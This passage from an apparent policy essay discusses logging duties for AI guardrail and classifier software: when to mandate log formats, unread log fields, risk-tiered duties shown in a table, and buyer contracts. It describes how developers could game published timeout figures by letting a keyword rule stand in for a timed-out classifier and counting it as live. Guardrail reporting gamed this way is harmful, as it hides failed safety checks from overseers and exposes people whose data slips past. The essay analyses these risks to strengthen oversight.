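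Regulators could also mandate a format too early. The ISO/IEC 24970 draft states that developers "cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running", and that the relevance of events can change later. If a law had made Sharif's five outcomes compulsory, for example, developers would have had to record the customer file as a success, and adding a better value might have taken years. This risk is a good reason to put the distinction in law and leave the vocabulary to standards, which committees can revise more easily. It is a weaker reason to leave the duty as open as Article 12 does, because a company can then satisfy the wording with a log that doesn't show its failures.

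The objection that nobody will read the new fields is harder to answer, because some of what Wu's assistant and the KinyaMed project recorded went unread. A legal duty could make this worse if companies respond by storing everything without reading it. Publishing rates and testing labels would at least require somebody to open the log regularly, but that person might not understand the numbers or have the authority to act on them.

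Companies might also try to improve the published numbers without improving the system. To report fewer timeouts, a developer could have a keyword rule answer in the classifier's place and count the result as live. Reports should therefore list each component separately. A company could also reduce timeouts by extending its time limit from 300 milliseconds to a second, which would be welcome because the classifier would examine more emails.

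These objections are good reasons to match the duties to the harm that a missed item could do, as CEN's draft does for traceability:

| If a check misses something | Reasonable duties |
|---|---|
| Little lasting harm, such as a rude message to a colleague | Count fallbacks and reused verdicts |
| Harm that someone can repair, such as a wrong calendar entry | Label every source and keep old rules |
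| Harm that nobody can undo, or a decision about someone's job, credit or health | All five duties, with outside testing |

By this measure, the office assistant would have different duties for different actions. Meeting invitations need little more than a monthly count. Emails with customer data belong in the last row, because nobody can recall a file once a fraudster has it. Yet the AI Act would probably not classify the assistant as high-risk, because the Act sorts systems by their area of use. That approach is simpler to administer but misses dangerous actions by ordinary office software.

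Buyers of guardrail software can get clearer logs sooner through their contracts than through legislation. A company choosing a guardrail can already require the seller to label fallbacks and cached verdicts in the exported log. Before signing, it can test the fallback label by making a check time out.
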